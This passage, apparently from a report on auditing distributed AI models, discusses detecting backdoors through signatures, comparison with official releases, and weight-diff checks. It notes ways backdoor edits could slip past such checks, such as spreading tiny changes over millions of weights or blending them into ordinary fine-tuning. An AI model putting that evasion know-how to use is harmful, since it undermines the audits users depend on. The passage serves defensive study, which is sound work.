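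A signature doesn't show that the model was safe when the developer signed it. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model with their own key, and an insider can alter a model before the developer signs it. Tanveer makes a similar point about tools that identify a model's ancestry from its weights and other data. Such a tool may correctly identify a file as a descendant of Llama without showing whether someone added a backdoor.

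If the manifest names a base model, the auditor can also compare the file with the official release of that model. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, one changed weight disproves the claim. For a compressed copy, the auditor could repeat the compression on the official release and compare the results, as long as the publisher gives the exact software and settings. An unexplained difference would be a good reason to reject the file, even if it turned out to be harmless.

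For a fine-tuned model, the comparison shows where the weights changed and by how much, but the auditor still has to judge whether those changes match the stated purpose. Zeng and colleagues suggest looking for a few rows of weights that changed a lot, since ordinary fine-tuning and compression usually spread changes widely. This would suit Lazarus, but it could miss the edits by Liu and colleagues that changed millions of weights slightly. An attacker could also make an edit less conspicuous by combining it with ordinary fine-tuning, but the studies of direct edits didn't test how well this works.

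The declared base also has to be trustworthy. If the official release already contained a backdoor, an exact copy will match it and contain the backdoor too. To catch an insider's late edit, the developer would need earlier checkpoints that the insider couldn't change and a record of the training that should have happened between them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training computation itself, including its random numbers. That could rule out the hidden tampering in their proof, but it would take considerably more work than normal training.
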